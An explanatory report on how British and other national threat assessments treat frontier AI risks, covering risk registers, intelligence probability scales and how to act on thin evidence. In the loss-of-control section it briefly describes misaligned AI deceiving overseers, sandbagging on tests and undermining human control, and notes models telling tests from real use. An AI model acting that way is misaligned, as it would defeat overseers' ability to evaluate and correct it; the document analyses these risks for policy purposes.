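# Frontier AI risks in national threat assessments: acting on uncertain science

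## National assessments, frontier AI and the problem of thin evidence

A national threat assessment is a government document that describes or ranks dangers to the country. These assessments have long covered floods, pandemics, terrorism and hostile states, and since 2023 some have also covered risks from the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some of these risks have already caused harm, but others have never materialised, and scientists dispute whether they will.

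On 16 October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave his annual public account of threats to the country. One potential future risk he named was "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the upper house of Parliament, then prepared a paper for a January 2026 debate on that warning. According to the paper, experts agreed that the AI systems of the time could not undermine human control, but disagreed about "when, if ever" systems that actively did so would become a significant risk.

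The two statements are compatible. McCallum said he was not making a forecast, and argued only that a security service should think about the danger early. But a minister who reads both still has to decide whether to spend money, legislate or wait, and neither statement includes a probability. The warnings have since grown sharper. On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, who heads the foreign intelligence service MI6, spoke of "emerging, potentially catastrophic risks" from AI, according to ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026).

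### Registers, intelligence assessments and scientific syntheses

Official statements about AI risk come in several kinds of document, and much confusion follows from reading one kind as if it were another.

A risk register is a government list of possible emergencies, each rated for likelihood and impact. Civil servants write it to help people such as local emergency planners, utility managers and disaster relief charities prepare. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal document, the National Security Risk Assessment. According to the web version of the *National Risk Register*, it covers malicious attacks and accidents that would have a substantial effect, at a national level, on the country's safety, security or critical systems.

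British officials also separate acute risks from chronic ones. An acute risk is a discrete event that needs an emergency response. Defence Online (2026) reported that the 2026 register has new acute entries for cyberattacks on water infrastructure and on police systems. A chronic risk is a long-running pressure that erodes security or makes acute risks worse. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers these separately, with 26 entries ranging from biosecurity to the economy. Officials class AI as a chronic risk, as Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis confirmed in a written answer of February 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He added that the science department keeps a separate register for AI risks, which includes loss-of-control scenarios.

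Intelligence agencies write threat assessments for ministers, officials and legislators. The best-known public example is the Annual Threat Assessment, which the US Director of National Intelligence presents to Congress. The yearly speech by Ken McCallum, the Director General of MI5, is a looser British counterpart. Analysts ask who wishes to harm the country, what they can do and what they will probably do next. This method suits terrorist groups and hostile states, because they have intentions that an agency can try to discover. McCallum conceded in 2025 that AI "may never 'mean' us harm", so the method suits an AI system outside human control rather badly.

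Agencies also try to reach one agreed judgement. In October 2026 McCallum announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, with experts from the National Crime Agency, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. He said it would give government "a single version of the truth", according to a Politico Europe report cited in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre as OpenAI tells MPs more* (Constantin, 2026). Without the centre, departments might bring ministers competing views.

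In a scientific synthesis, by contrast, researchers set out the competing views, judge what the published studies support, and mark where the evidence stops. Anyone can use the result, including the officials who write the other two kinds of document. The main synthesis on advanced AI began with the governments that met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. Its second edition is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads a writing team of more than 30 people. An advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations comments on the drafts, but the writers have full discretion over the content. They make no policy recommendations. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also issued a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, which *Frontier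 AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites alongside the Bengio report.

Some of the same people contribute to more than one of the three kinds of document. The AI Security Institute supplies experts to MI5's new centre, and its staff also help to run the secretariat of the international report. This is a sensible use of scarce expertise, but it means that a reader who treats a risk's appearance in all three as three independent confirmations will count some evidence twice.

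### Frontier AI and three of its risks

General-purpose AI models can perform many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing computer code and operating software, whereas older systems did one job each. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so evidence about it goes out of date quickly as better models appear. Bengio and colleagues estimated that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably finish some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Their evidence stops in December 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

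Three risks from frontier AI recur in the national assessments and in the scientific literature.

AI-assisted cyberattack is the most familiar of these risks. Models can find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them, and criminals and state-backed groups already use models this way. Defenders use the same abilities to find and repair weaknesses first, so the risk depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more.

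For biological weapons, the central term is uplift, meaning the extra ability an AI system gives someone over what they could do with other tools. If a model correctly explains how to grow a bacterium but a textbook explains it equally well, the uplift is close to zero. To measure uplift, researchers must compare people who have the model with similar people who have only the internet and a library, which is much harder than checking whether the model's answers are correct.

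Uplift also depends on who receives it. CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) quotes McCallum's worry that "comparatively low sophistication actors" might gain it. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London saw states and well-resourced groups as the more immediate concern. In remarks that Constantin repeats from the Guardian, she said that AI "amplifies expertise that is already there", and that know-how, materials, equipment and delivery remain large obstacles. Help for novices would increase the number of people who could attempt an attack, while help for experts would increase the damage that a few capable groups could do. Evidence about one of these effects is therefore of little use in judging the other.

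Loss of control occurs when AI systems operate outside human oversight and people cannot readily regain control. The danger need not come from a human wrongdoer. The House of Lords Library, drawing on the 2025 edition of the international report, describes a passive and an active form.

In passive loss of control, people stop exercising real oversight. This may happen because the system's decisions are too fast or opaque to follow, because staff trust its outputs too much, or because a company hands over more and more tasks as its competitors do the same. In active loss of control, the AI system itself undermines human control. Someone may have designed it to do so, either to cause harm or to protect the system from interference. The system could also be misaligned, meaning that its behaviour conflicts with what people intended, for instance because developers specified a goal badly. Such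 a system might deceive its overseers, including by deliberately performing below its true ability on a test. Researchers call this sandbagging, and it would make the evidence look more reassuring than it should.

The expert disagreement in the parliamentary briefing concerns only active loss of control. Passive loss of control could happen gradually, with no single event for emergency services to respond to, and it fits the British idea of a chronic risk well. Active loss of control would look much more like an acute risk. Officials who list "AI" under a single heading therefore have not yet specified which of these risks they mean.

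### Known odds, unknown odds and disagreement

The evidence for these risks is thin in different ways. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty. Under risk, people know the odds, either by calculation, as with dice, or from a long record of similar cases. In one of Knight's examples, a champagne producer loses a nearly constant proportion of bottles to bursting, and so can treat the breakage as an ordinary cost. Under uncertainty, nobody knows the odds, because the case is too unlike earlier ones to be grouped with them and counted.

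Not everyone accepts that the line is so sharp. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage developed the view that probability measures a person's degree of belief, as revealed by the odds at which they would bet. On this view, one can assign a probability to anything, including an event without precedent, but some probabilities are based on much more evidence than others. A hydrologist might give a flood a 5% chance based on a century of records, while an AI researcher gives some novel disaster a 5% chance based on a hunch. One more dry year would barely change the hydrologist's estimate, whereas a single good experiment might move the researcher's to 0.1% or 40%. A government that sees only "5%" in both cases is missing information it needs about how much evidence supports each estimate.

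Disagreement among experts is different from uncertainty. Two forecasters may each be confident in their own estimate, one of 1% and the other of 50%, and leave the official who reads both uncertain. Experts can also agree that nobody knows the answer. The policy literature calls the hardest combination of the two "deep uncertainty", in which experts cannot agree on the model of the problem or on the probabilities. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the research organisation RAND gave the term its standard definition in 2003, which also includes disagreement over how to value the possible outcomes.

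Cyberattack comes closest to Knight's risk. Agencies and security firms can count incidents, but last year's rate is a poor guide to next year's because attackers adapt and their tools improve. There is no comparable record for biological weapons. McCallum said in October 2026 that AI's potential in this area had not yet been realised, CNN reported. Experts largely agree on the steps an attacker would have to take, from obtaining a pathogen to delivering it, but disagree about how much AI helps with each. Active loss of control involves deep uncertainty in the full sense, because experts dispute even whether advanced systems would tend to resist control.

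Rating likelihood and impact in a risk register works much better for floods, which have a long record, than for loss of control over AI. A precise-looking rating for loss of control can hide how much less evidence supports it.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting policy problem the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about the effects. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures. If they wait for conclusive evidence, society may stay exposed to serious damage.

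The evidence may not improve with time alone. The same researchers describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in the world. Tests often overstate a model's practical usefulness because real work is messier than test tasks. But models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold important information, and by the time outsiders have studied one model carefully, its developer has usually released a successor.

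In 2025, some AI companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help towards biological weapons, though nobody had shown that they would. The companies released the models with additional safeguards. In effect, they treated the failure to exclude the danger as sufficient reason to act, at least when the action did not keep the product off the market. It is much more contentious whether a government should apply the same standard to a law, which binds everyone and is harder to withdraw.

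How difficult it is to choose between acting early and waiting for evidence depends on disputed facts. An early measure does little harm if officials can easily reverse it. It does more if it drives research abroad or creates groups with an interest in defending it. The choice also depends on how the missing evidence would arrive. Careful experiments might supply it within a year or two, which is a reason to wait. But for some dangers the first conclusive evidence might be the disaster itself, and officials who waited for proof would in effect be choosing not to prevent it.

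Some argue that governments should act before the evidence is settled if the harm could be severe and irreversible. Critics respond that policies based on speculative risks will probably address the wrong problems, and will restrict freedom and divert money and attention from harms that people can already observe. Others want governments and developers to produce the missing evidence under if-then commitments, which are promises to take a specified measure if a specified capability or warning sign appears.

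## How a disputed risk gets into a national assessment

Officials can list a risk before scientists agree about it and well before ministers choose between these positions. To enter a risk in Britain's register, they need a plausible scenario and a rating of its likelihood and impact, and they must give reviewers a chance to object. Penny Mordaunt, then the minister responsible, told a Lords committee in published evidence that planning is the "prime purpose" of the classified assessment behind the register. People often plan for things they do not expect to happen, so officials can include a risk even if most experts think it will not occur.

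### From a department's scenario to a score

Risk assessment starts in government departments. The Cabinet Office, in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), describes a system in which a lead department is responsible for each risk, assesses it and leads the planning for it. Each department looks for risks within its own policy area, so the environment department covers environmental ones. This gives every listed risk a responsible minister. The system suits AI less well, because a single AI failure could affect banking, health and energy at once, and a different department is responsible for each.

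The owner then writes a reasonable worst-case scenario. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) defines this as the worst plausible form of the risk, once officials have discounted highly unlikely variations. The department consults its chief scientific adviser, outside experts, other departments, the intelligence agencies and industry. But in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning called the scenario a subjective judgement, falling somewhere between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one.

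Records of past floods limit how far two careful officials can differ over what is plausible. With loss of control, the scientific dispute affects which scenario officials choose, before anyone estimates its probability. A department that mostly consulted sceptics might describe AI agents disrupting payments for a week. A department with different advisers might describe a permanent loss of human authority. Both could say that they had left out the highly unlikely variations. The choice would also affect the ratings for both likelihood and impact, since the milder event is more likely and does less damage.

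Next the department rates likelihood, the chance that the scenario will occur at least once in the assessment period. For accidents and natural hazards, the period is five years, and officials use data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious risks, it is two years. Analysts weigh an attacker's intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability, then convert the result to a percentage so that terrorism and storms can be plotted on the same chart.

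Impact has seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Officials score each from 0 to 5 and combine the scores into one. They mainly count harm inside the United Kingdom, even if the event happens abroad.

Panels of technical and scientific experts then review the work, each under an independent chair. The panels challenge the department, add information, point out uncertainty and help resolve inconsistent impact scores. The published method does not require them to reach a consensus. In the process that the Lords committee described in 2021, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, senior security officials and ministerial committees gave the final approval. The experts may still disagree after all these steps. Officials give both scores a confidence rating, and on the individual risk pages they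 draw lines from the plotted point to show how uncertain its position is.

The 2025 edition has 89 risks, and scores them on these bands:

| Score | Likelihood in the period | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
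| 5 | Above 25% | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions |

(The small overlaps in the casualties column are in the original.) Each likelihood band is about five times higher than the one below it, compared with ten times in the 2019 assessment. The UK government explains that the highest likelihood score begins at only 25% because every risk in the assessment is relatively unlikely.

Five risks are in the top row for overall impact: a pandemic, a civil nuclear accident, a radiation release from a nuclear site overseas, a larger-scale chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, and failure of the national electricity transmission system. A nuclear miscalculation between other countries is one row down, in the same cell as low temperatures and snow. The two can share a cell because the scores mostly leave out foreign deaths and describe only one chosen scenario for each risk.

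### Why chronic risks get no score

This method works only for events that either happen within the period or do not. It is not useful to estimate the probability that a pressure will occur when it is already present. Antimicrobial resistance, for example, already exists, and planners want to know how much worse it will become and how many more people would die in a pandemic if antibiotics no longer worked against secondary infections. Chronic risks last appeared in the register in 2020. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* explains that this is because they are systemic and enduring, which makes traditional probabilistic impact assessments "less effective".

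The replacement has three stages. A team from the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science gathered published evidence on each risk and asked officials and academics to challenge it. The team then used existing government scenarios about the future, and ran workshops where there were none. Finally, it mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another. The guidance includes a version of this exercise that organisations can run themselves. They pick several chronic risks, write short stories in which the risks combine, and trace the consequences over two to three years, then three to five, then up to twenty. In one example, AI-designed ransomware becomes more common while firms cannot find enough skilled people to defend themselves.

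AI is on this list, which does not require agreement on a risk's probability, but planners get less from the entry. Without a score, a minister cannot use it to judge whether AI deserves more money than flooding. The mitigations listed for each risk are examples and may not be current policy. Updates are also slower. The government described the chronic analysis as a snapshot and planned the next one for some time before the end of the Parliament, whereas officials can now revise the classified assessment of acute risks whenever the evidence changes.

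The 2025 register noted that advances in AI have implications for both chronic and acute risks. The definitions do not prevent a department from using the scoring method to assess active loss of control.

### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence assessments

Intelligence analysts seldom have good statistics either, and they express likelihood in words with fixed meanings. Britain's Defence Intelligence organisation developed a common vocabulary in the early 2000s, according to the UK government. An updated form, the probability yardstick, now applies across the British assessment community, and the government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out its ranges. The American equivalent is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It allows two sets of terms, and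 the table shows one of them.

| British term | Approximate range | American term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
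| Almost certain | 95% to under 100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

Terms such as "remote chance" stop readers from taking a judgement as more precise than it is, but they don't describe the evidence behind it. A hydrologist and an AI researcher who both estimate a 5% risk would both write "remote chance", however different their evidence. British analysts therefore also rate their analytic confidence as high, moderate or low, after considering how good their information is, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They also explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where they can, what would reduce it. American analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers easily confuse "high confidence" with "highly likely".

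Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, named after the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, analysts should also distinguish judgements based on available information from those based only on assumptions. For active loss of control, that distinction might help a minister more than the probability would. A scientific dispute does not excuse analysts from making a judgement. ODNI tells US analysts not to avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong, and to consider alternatives when an improbable event could have a large effect.

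The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) applied the British yardstick to AI in May 2025, in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It judged that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient. It saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged or did not change. It considered fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" in that period.

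On the yardstick, "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%, though many readers would take it as a reassurance. An event with a 30% chance would get the highest likelihood score in the risk register. The published assessment also has no confidence ratings, so readers cannot tell whether the judgement about automated attacks was firmer or weaker than the others. The analysts did warn that the technology was changing fast and that technical surprise was likely, which suggests that they would have lowered their confidence rating at least for the subject's volatility.

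### Loss of control at three probabilities

Suppose a department decides to score active loss of control as an acute, non-malicious risk. Three advisers read the same evidence and put the chance of the risk's scenario occurring within five years at 0.1%, 2% and 20%. These figures are illustrative.

| Five-year probability | Register score | British yardstick | American standard |
|---|---|---|---|
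| 0.1% | 1 | Remote chance | Below the lowest printed band |
| 2% | 3 | Remote chance | Almost no chance |
| 20% | 4 | Highly unlikely | On the line between "very unlikely" and "unlikely" |

The register separates the three estimates better than the intelligence vocabulary does. "Remote chance" covers both 0.1% and 2%, although the second is twenty times the first. But the register needs a single score. The average of the three estimates is about 7.4%, which scores 4, while the middle estimate scores 3. An uncertainty line long enough to include all three estimates would cross four of the five likelihood columns.

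The label "non-malicious" also affects the score. If somebody had deliberately built the system to escape control, officials might class the risk as malicious and assess it over two years instead of five. At a constant rate, a 2% chance over five years becomes about 0.8% over two, which lowers the score from 3 to 2 even though the danger is the same. If the danger is growing as AI improves, the chance over the first two years is lower still.

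The scale loses the most information on impact. A disaster that reached the top band on every dimension, with 2,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions of pounds in damage, would score 5. A catastrophe that killed 20 million people and ended organised government would also score 5, because that is the highest score. The bands for deaths rise about fivefold at each step. At that rate, it would take seven bands to cover the range from 1,000 deaths to the whole UK population of about 69 million, but the register has only one.

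This can reverse a ranking. A 20% chance of 2,000 deaths amounts to 400 expected deaths, and a 0.1% chance of 20 million deaths amounts to 20,000. Both risks score 5 for impact, but the first scores 4 for likelihood and the second scores 1, so the first looks more serious on the chart even though its expected death toll is one-fiftieth of the second's.

Officials can reasonably defend the open-ended top band as adequate for planning responses. A register helps hospitals, councils and utilities prepare, and a local plan for 20 million deaths would be of little use. But the band is a poor guide to spending on prevention, where the difference between a large disaster and a civilisational one matters a great deal.

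### How much evidence is enough?

Someone has to decide when the evidence is good enough to call a scenario plausible. In "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that facts alone cannot settle such a decision. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand more certainty that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk.

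Whether to list a risk depends on its probability and on how bad each possible error would be. Let *p* be the probability of the scenario, *C* the loss from listing a risk that never materialises, and *L* the avoidable loss from leaving out one that does. Listing is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *L*). If a wrong omission is 4 times as bad as a wrong listing, the threshold is 20%. If it is 49 times as bad, the threshold is 2%, and at 999 times it is 0.1%. Two officials who agree about the science can therefore disagree about listing if they weigh the errors differently. *L* counts only harm that listing would have prevented, so if nobody would act on the entry, *L* is zero and listing is not worthwhile at any probability.

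Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in "Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses" (1956), arguing that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and leave decisions to the people who face the consequences. One finding can inform many decisions with different stakes. For example, whether a batch of vaccine is safe enough may depend on whether the patients are children or animals. Scientists can report the same probability for both uses, even though no single threshold for acceptance could be right for both.

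Rudner had anticipated this move. He said that announcing a 2% probability for a hypothesis means accepting another hypothesis, that 2% is the right figure, so the same problem returns. Jeffrey answered that a person can have a degree of belief without accepting any claim about that degree. This seems right for a private belief but is less persuasive for a government assessment, where an official must choose a number, defend it before a panel and get ministers to approve it. That is a public act, with foreseeable harm if the number is wrong.

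Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research. In "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000), she examined studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer. Pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which growths were malignant. Calling the borderline cases malignant risked needless regulation, while calling them benign risked harm to the public. Such choices became part of the data before anyone calculated a probability. AI researchers face a similar choice when they must record a model's false answer in a test as either deception or confusion.

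None of this permits officials to inflate a probability because the outcome would be terrible. Douglas argued in her later book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may not replace evidence. Impact already has its own score in the register, so an analyst who raises the likelihood of loss of control because of the stakes also counts the stakes twice.

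Jeffrey's view is the better rule for filling in the likelihood column. Analysts should give the probability they believe is right, with its range and their confidence in it, and ministers should set the threshold. Rudner's argument applies fully to deciding whether to list a risk and which scenario to use, because "plausible" and "highly unlikely" are thresholds too. Departments now largely set these case by case. Officials could make the value judgement visible by stating the lowest probability at which they would still write a scenario for a catastrophic risk. The chronic list has no probabilities, so Jeffrey's division of labour isn't possible there, and the judgements of scientists and officials are much harder to separate.

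Officials also have a personal incentive to list risks. David Blagden, an academic who gave evidence to the Lords committee, suggested that risk lists keep growing because "We do not want to be proven wrong". An official may be blamed after a disaster for leaving a risk out, but almost never for including an unnecessary one. Officials may therefore set a much lower threshold for listing a risk than would best serve the public, which would make an entry weaker evidence of serious danger.

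### The Lords committee's objections and the government's reply

The committee began work in 2020, during a pandemic for which the country had planned badly. It concluded that the chart of likelihood against impact "may be misleading and lead to a false sense of confidence". For many risks, particularly malicious ones, officials could not estimate likelihood to within a factor of ten. Each column on the chart represented a tenfold increase in likelihood at the time, so a risk could be placed a whole column away from where it belonged.

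Its other complaints apply just as directly to AI. The classified assessment at that time looked only two years ahead. Roger Hargreaves, who directed the Cabinet Office secretariat in charge of it, defended the short period on the grounds that uncertainty grows with time. But Sir Patrick Vallance, then Government Chief Scientific Adviser, said, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute added that a technological risk can move quickly from low to high likelihood, and proposed that officials also assess this "velocity". Sir John Beddington, an earlier Chief Scientific Adviser, objected to averaging different kinds of harm into one impact score.

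The committee wanted several scenarios for any risk that could take different forms, and a second chart comparing impact with vulnerability. It also wanted a five-year assessment period with annual reassessment, and a fifteen-year assessment for chronic risks, unlikely risks and the most significant ones. It recommended grouping risks as the German risk researcher Ortwin Renn does, by how much people know about them and how they should be managed. One of his classes covers risks whose likelihood and impact are both highly uncertain, and another covers uncertain damage that would be irreversible, persistent and widespread. Loss of control would fit either class better than a single cell on the chart.

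Ministers accepted much of this. In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), they agreed to use multiple scenarios where these would reduce uncertainty and where the impacts and the response needed would differ. They extended the assessment period to as much as five years for some risks, promised continuous updating, and said they would assess chronic risks separately. They kept the two-year limit for malicious risks because they considered uncertainty beyond that "unacceptably high". They promised only to consider Renn's classes and a stronger focus on vulnerability, and did not adopt the fifteen-year assessment.

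The two-year limit is hard to reconcile with the committee's argument about velocity. If analysts cannot judge how AI will help attackers in year four, they could say so with a wide range and a low confidence rating. Leaving out the later years gives planners no warning about them, and some defences take longer than two years to build.

Stephen Cave, who directed a Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence, made a more basic objection to the committee in January 2021, according to its *Corrected oral evidence* (2021). He thought it was a mistake to look for discrete AI risks to put on a chart beside flooding, because AI is a general technology like steam or electricity. A committee studying the steam engine two centuries ago, he said, might have worried about exploding boilers and missed industrialised warfare and rapid urbanisation. He proposed starting from bad outcomes, such as the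 collapse of critical infrastructure, and asking how AI makes each more likely.

When the committee gave similar advice, the Cabinet Office replied that it already plans for common consequences. It draws together the effects of all the listed risks and builds general capabilities to deal with them, whatever the cause. Those capabilities would help after any blackout, including one caused by an AI system. They would help much less if the AI system kept interfering with repairs, so planners would still need a separate scenario for active loss of control.

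## What national assessments have said about AI since 2023

British officials named AI in the National Risk Register in 2023 but have not given it a risk score. They have often described its dangers elsewhere, as have officials in Washington, Ottawa, Canberra and Beijing. Cyberattacks appear in most of these documents, usually as something that already happens, while biological weapons appear in fewer. Loss of control over AI appears mainly in speeches, research papers and governance documents, where risks do not need a score.

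### Britain in 2023: a category without an analysis

The UK Government (2023) published a new edition of its National Risk Register that August. Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, wrote in the foreword that technologies such as AI were bringing "opportunities, but also a number of risks". Officials put AI in a short section on chronic risks. Digital Watch, in *UK officially labels AI as chronic risk*, contrasted chronic risks with immediate dangers such as terrorist attacks. Officials gave fairly mild examples of harm, including more misinformation, and weaker economic competitiveness if the country handled AI badly.

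The government labelled AI a chronic risk but for almost two years published no assessment to go with the label. The Cabinet Office explained that chronic risks needed a separate process, which the government was still setting up.

Other parts of government went further that autumn, as ministers prepared for the Bletchley Park summit. In *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025* (2023), officials made a forecast that could later be checked, judging that over the following 18 months AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones. They expected digital harms such as cyberattacks and fraud to be the most likely and most serious.

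The Government Office for Science looked further ahead in *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023). It found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from highly capable systems that were misaligned or badly controlled, but added that many experts thought such a threat very unlikely. Saying that a threat can't be ruled out is a weak claim, because it fits a probability of one in ten thousand as well as one in ten. But this British government report discussed loss of control two years before MI5's director general spoke about it in public.

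The summit produced the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. "Catastrophic", the strongest word in the later British warnings, was therefore already in an agreed diplomatic text in November 2023.

Cyber analysts were the first to use calibrated language. In January 2024 the National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would almost certainly (a probability of at least 95% on the British yardstick) increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. The main British documents published since then contain no comparable judgement about AI and biological weapons, or about loss of control.

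### Frontier AI in the Chronic Risks Analysis

The UK government published the Chronic Risks Analysis, the first result of the promised process, on 8 July 2025. Its four-page chapter on AI focuses on frontier AI but states that many of the same risks apply to other systems.

In the chapter, the UK government lists biased decisions, data poisoning (planting harmful data to distort a system's outputs), threats to privacy and copyright, disinformation, fraud, child sexual abuse material and cyberattack. It also expects AI to disrupt some industries, which could reduce tax revenue as fewer people work, and to widen global inequality and use more energy. Officials worried that, in the short term, easier access to models, particularly open-source ones, could help less sophisticated attackers. In the longer term, they thought countries might enter an AI arms race, which would make it harder to agree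 on how to manage misuse.

The chapter mentions biological weapons only in its closing diagram, which links AI to other risks. A note beside the entry for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack reads "Frontier AI may be used to design bioweapons". The chapter does not discuss how much a model would help, or whom. The note mentions only design, although an attacker would still have to produce and deliver the weapon. Fifteen months later, McCallum called bioweapons the misuse of AI that worried him most.

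The chapter does not discuss loss of control. The nearest passage is in the definition, where officials wrote that rapid advances could end up "outpacing safety measures". They almost certainly knew about the subject, because the Government Office for Science helped to write the analysis and the chapter cites an annex to that office's 2023 paper on frontier AI. They may have thought the evidence too thin, or considered loss of control a matter for specialists in the science department. They gave no reason in the chapter, so a reader cannot tell whether they examined the risk and left it out or never considered including it.

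Officials expressed doubt almost entirely through verbs such as "could" and "may", and they used these verbs for harms with very different records. They wrote that AI "could" make fraud more convincing, though criminals were already using it for this, and that it "may" help to design a bioweapon, though nobody was known to have used it that way. The most precise figure in the chapter is for computing power. Citing a 2023 government review, officials wrote that the amount used to train models doubled every three to four months. They gave no figure for the likelihood of any harm.

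### MI5 names the risk

Most of McCallum's October 2025 speech, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, was about people. It described near-record numbers of terrorism investigations and fast-rising threats from hostile states (McCallum, 2025). McCallum supported this with counts but gave no such figures for AI. The Washington Times (2025) reported that MI5 had disrupted 19 late-stage attack plots since 2020, and that one in five of the people arrested in the previous year was under 17.

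He treated human use of AI as a present problem and autonomous AI as a possible future one. Protothema's *Warning from British intelligence on AI* (2025) reported that terrorists were using AI for propaganda and to identify targets, that state agents were using it to manipulate elections and improve their cyberattacks, and that MI5 was using it too. It also reported his warning that AI operating without human control could one day pose a threat.

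McCallum added caveats to the passage on autonomous AI. He said he would choose his words carefully because of the risk of hype and scaremongering, and that he was generally optimistic about technology. But he thought it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm.

The National Cyber Security Centre had published a judgement about AI only five months earlier that used the yardstick's terms for likelihood and gave a date of 2027. McCallum did neither, which was reasonable in a speech but means later readers cannot check whether he was right.

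In July, officials published a chronic risks analysis whose chapter on frontier AI did not discuss loss of control. In October, McCallum, the head of MI5, said in a public speech that MI5, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the AI Security Institute should all be thinking about it. Nothing suggests that the scientific evidence had changed greatly in those three months. The analysis was for planners who need to know what to prepare for, while McCallum was explaining what his organisation thinks about.

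### Two written answers and a new register

In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked the Cabinet Office whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis replied that officials keep all the risks under review to make sure they are "the most appropriate scenarios" for emergency preparedness (answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament). He pointed to the chronic list and to the science department's separate register of AI risks.

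Kanishka Narayan, a science minister, answered a related question on 5 March. According to Parallel Parliament, he said that the government was preparing for emerging AI risks, including "the possibility of very rapid progress" with transformative effects on society and national security. The Chronic Risks Analysis mostly covered uncertainty about what people might do with AI, while Narayan was allowing for uncertainty about AI itself, which might change faster than the planning cycle.

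By March 2026 the government had acknowledged loss of control over AI as a risk, but in a departmental register rather than the national one. That makes sense if only specialists can act on the risk. It is less useful to the hospitals, councils and utilities that plan from the national register, unless the science department shares the scenarios with them.

The UK government published the next National Risk Register on 14 July 2026, with a short guide for new readers. Officials kept AI as a chronic risk, and *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) gives "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as an example, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The register has 95 risks, counting 87 separate entries and eight linked scenarios. Defence Online counted seven new risks. None of the new entries in the guide is about AI itself, and the guide's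 list of the most significant risks has no AI entry.

AI does appear as a reason for adding other entries. The UK Government grouped several additions under technology and AI, because people now rely on connected systems that have weaknesses. One new entry, "digital resilience failure", draws on the global IT outage of July 2024, when a faulty update to security software crashed millions of computers. Two more cover data infrastructure, one for a cyberattack and the other for disruption from other causes. Officials also added entries for a cyberattack on water infrastructure, interference in democracy, serious disruption to the criminal justice system and accidental damage to the gas network.

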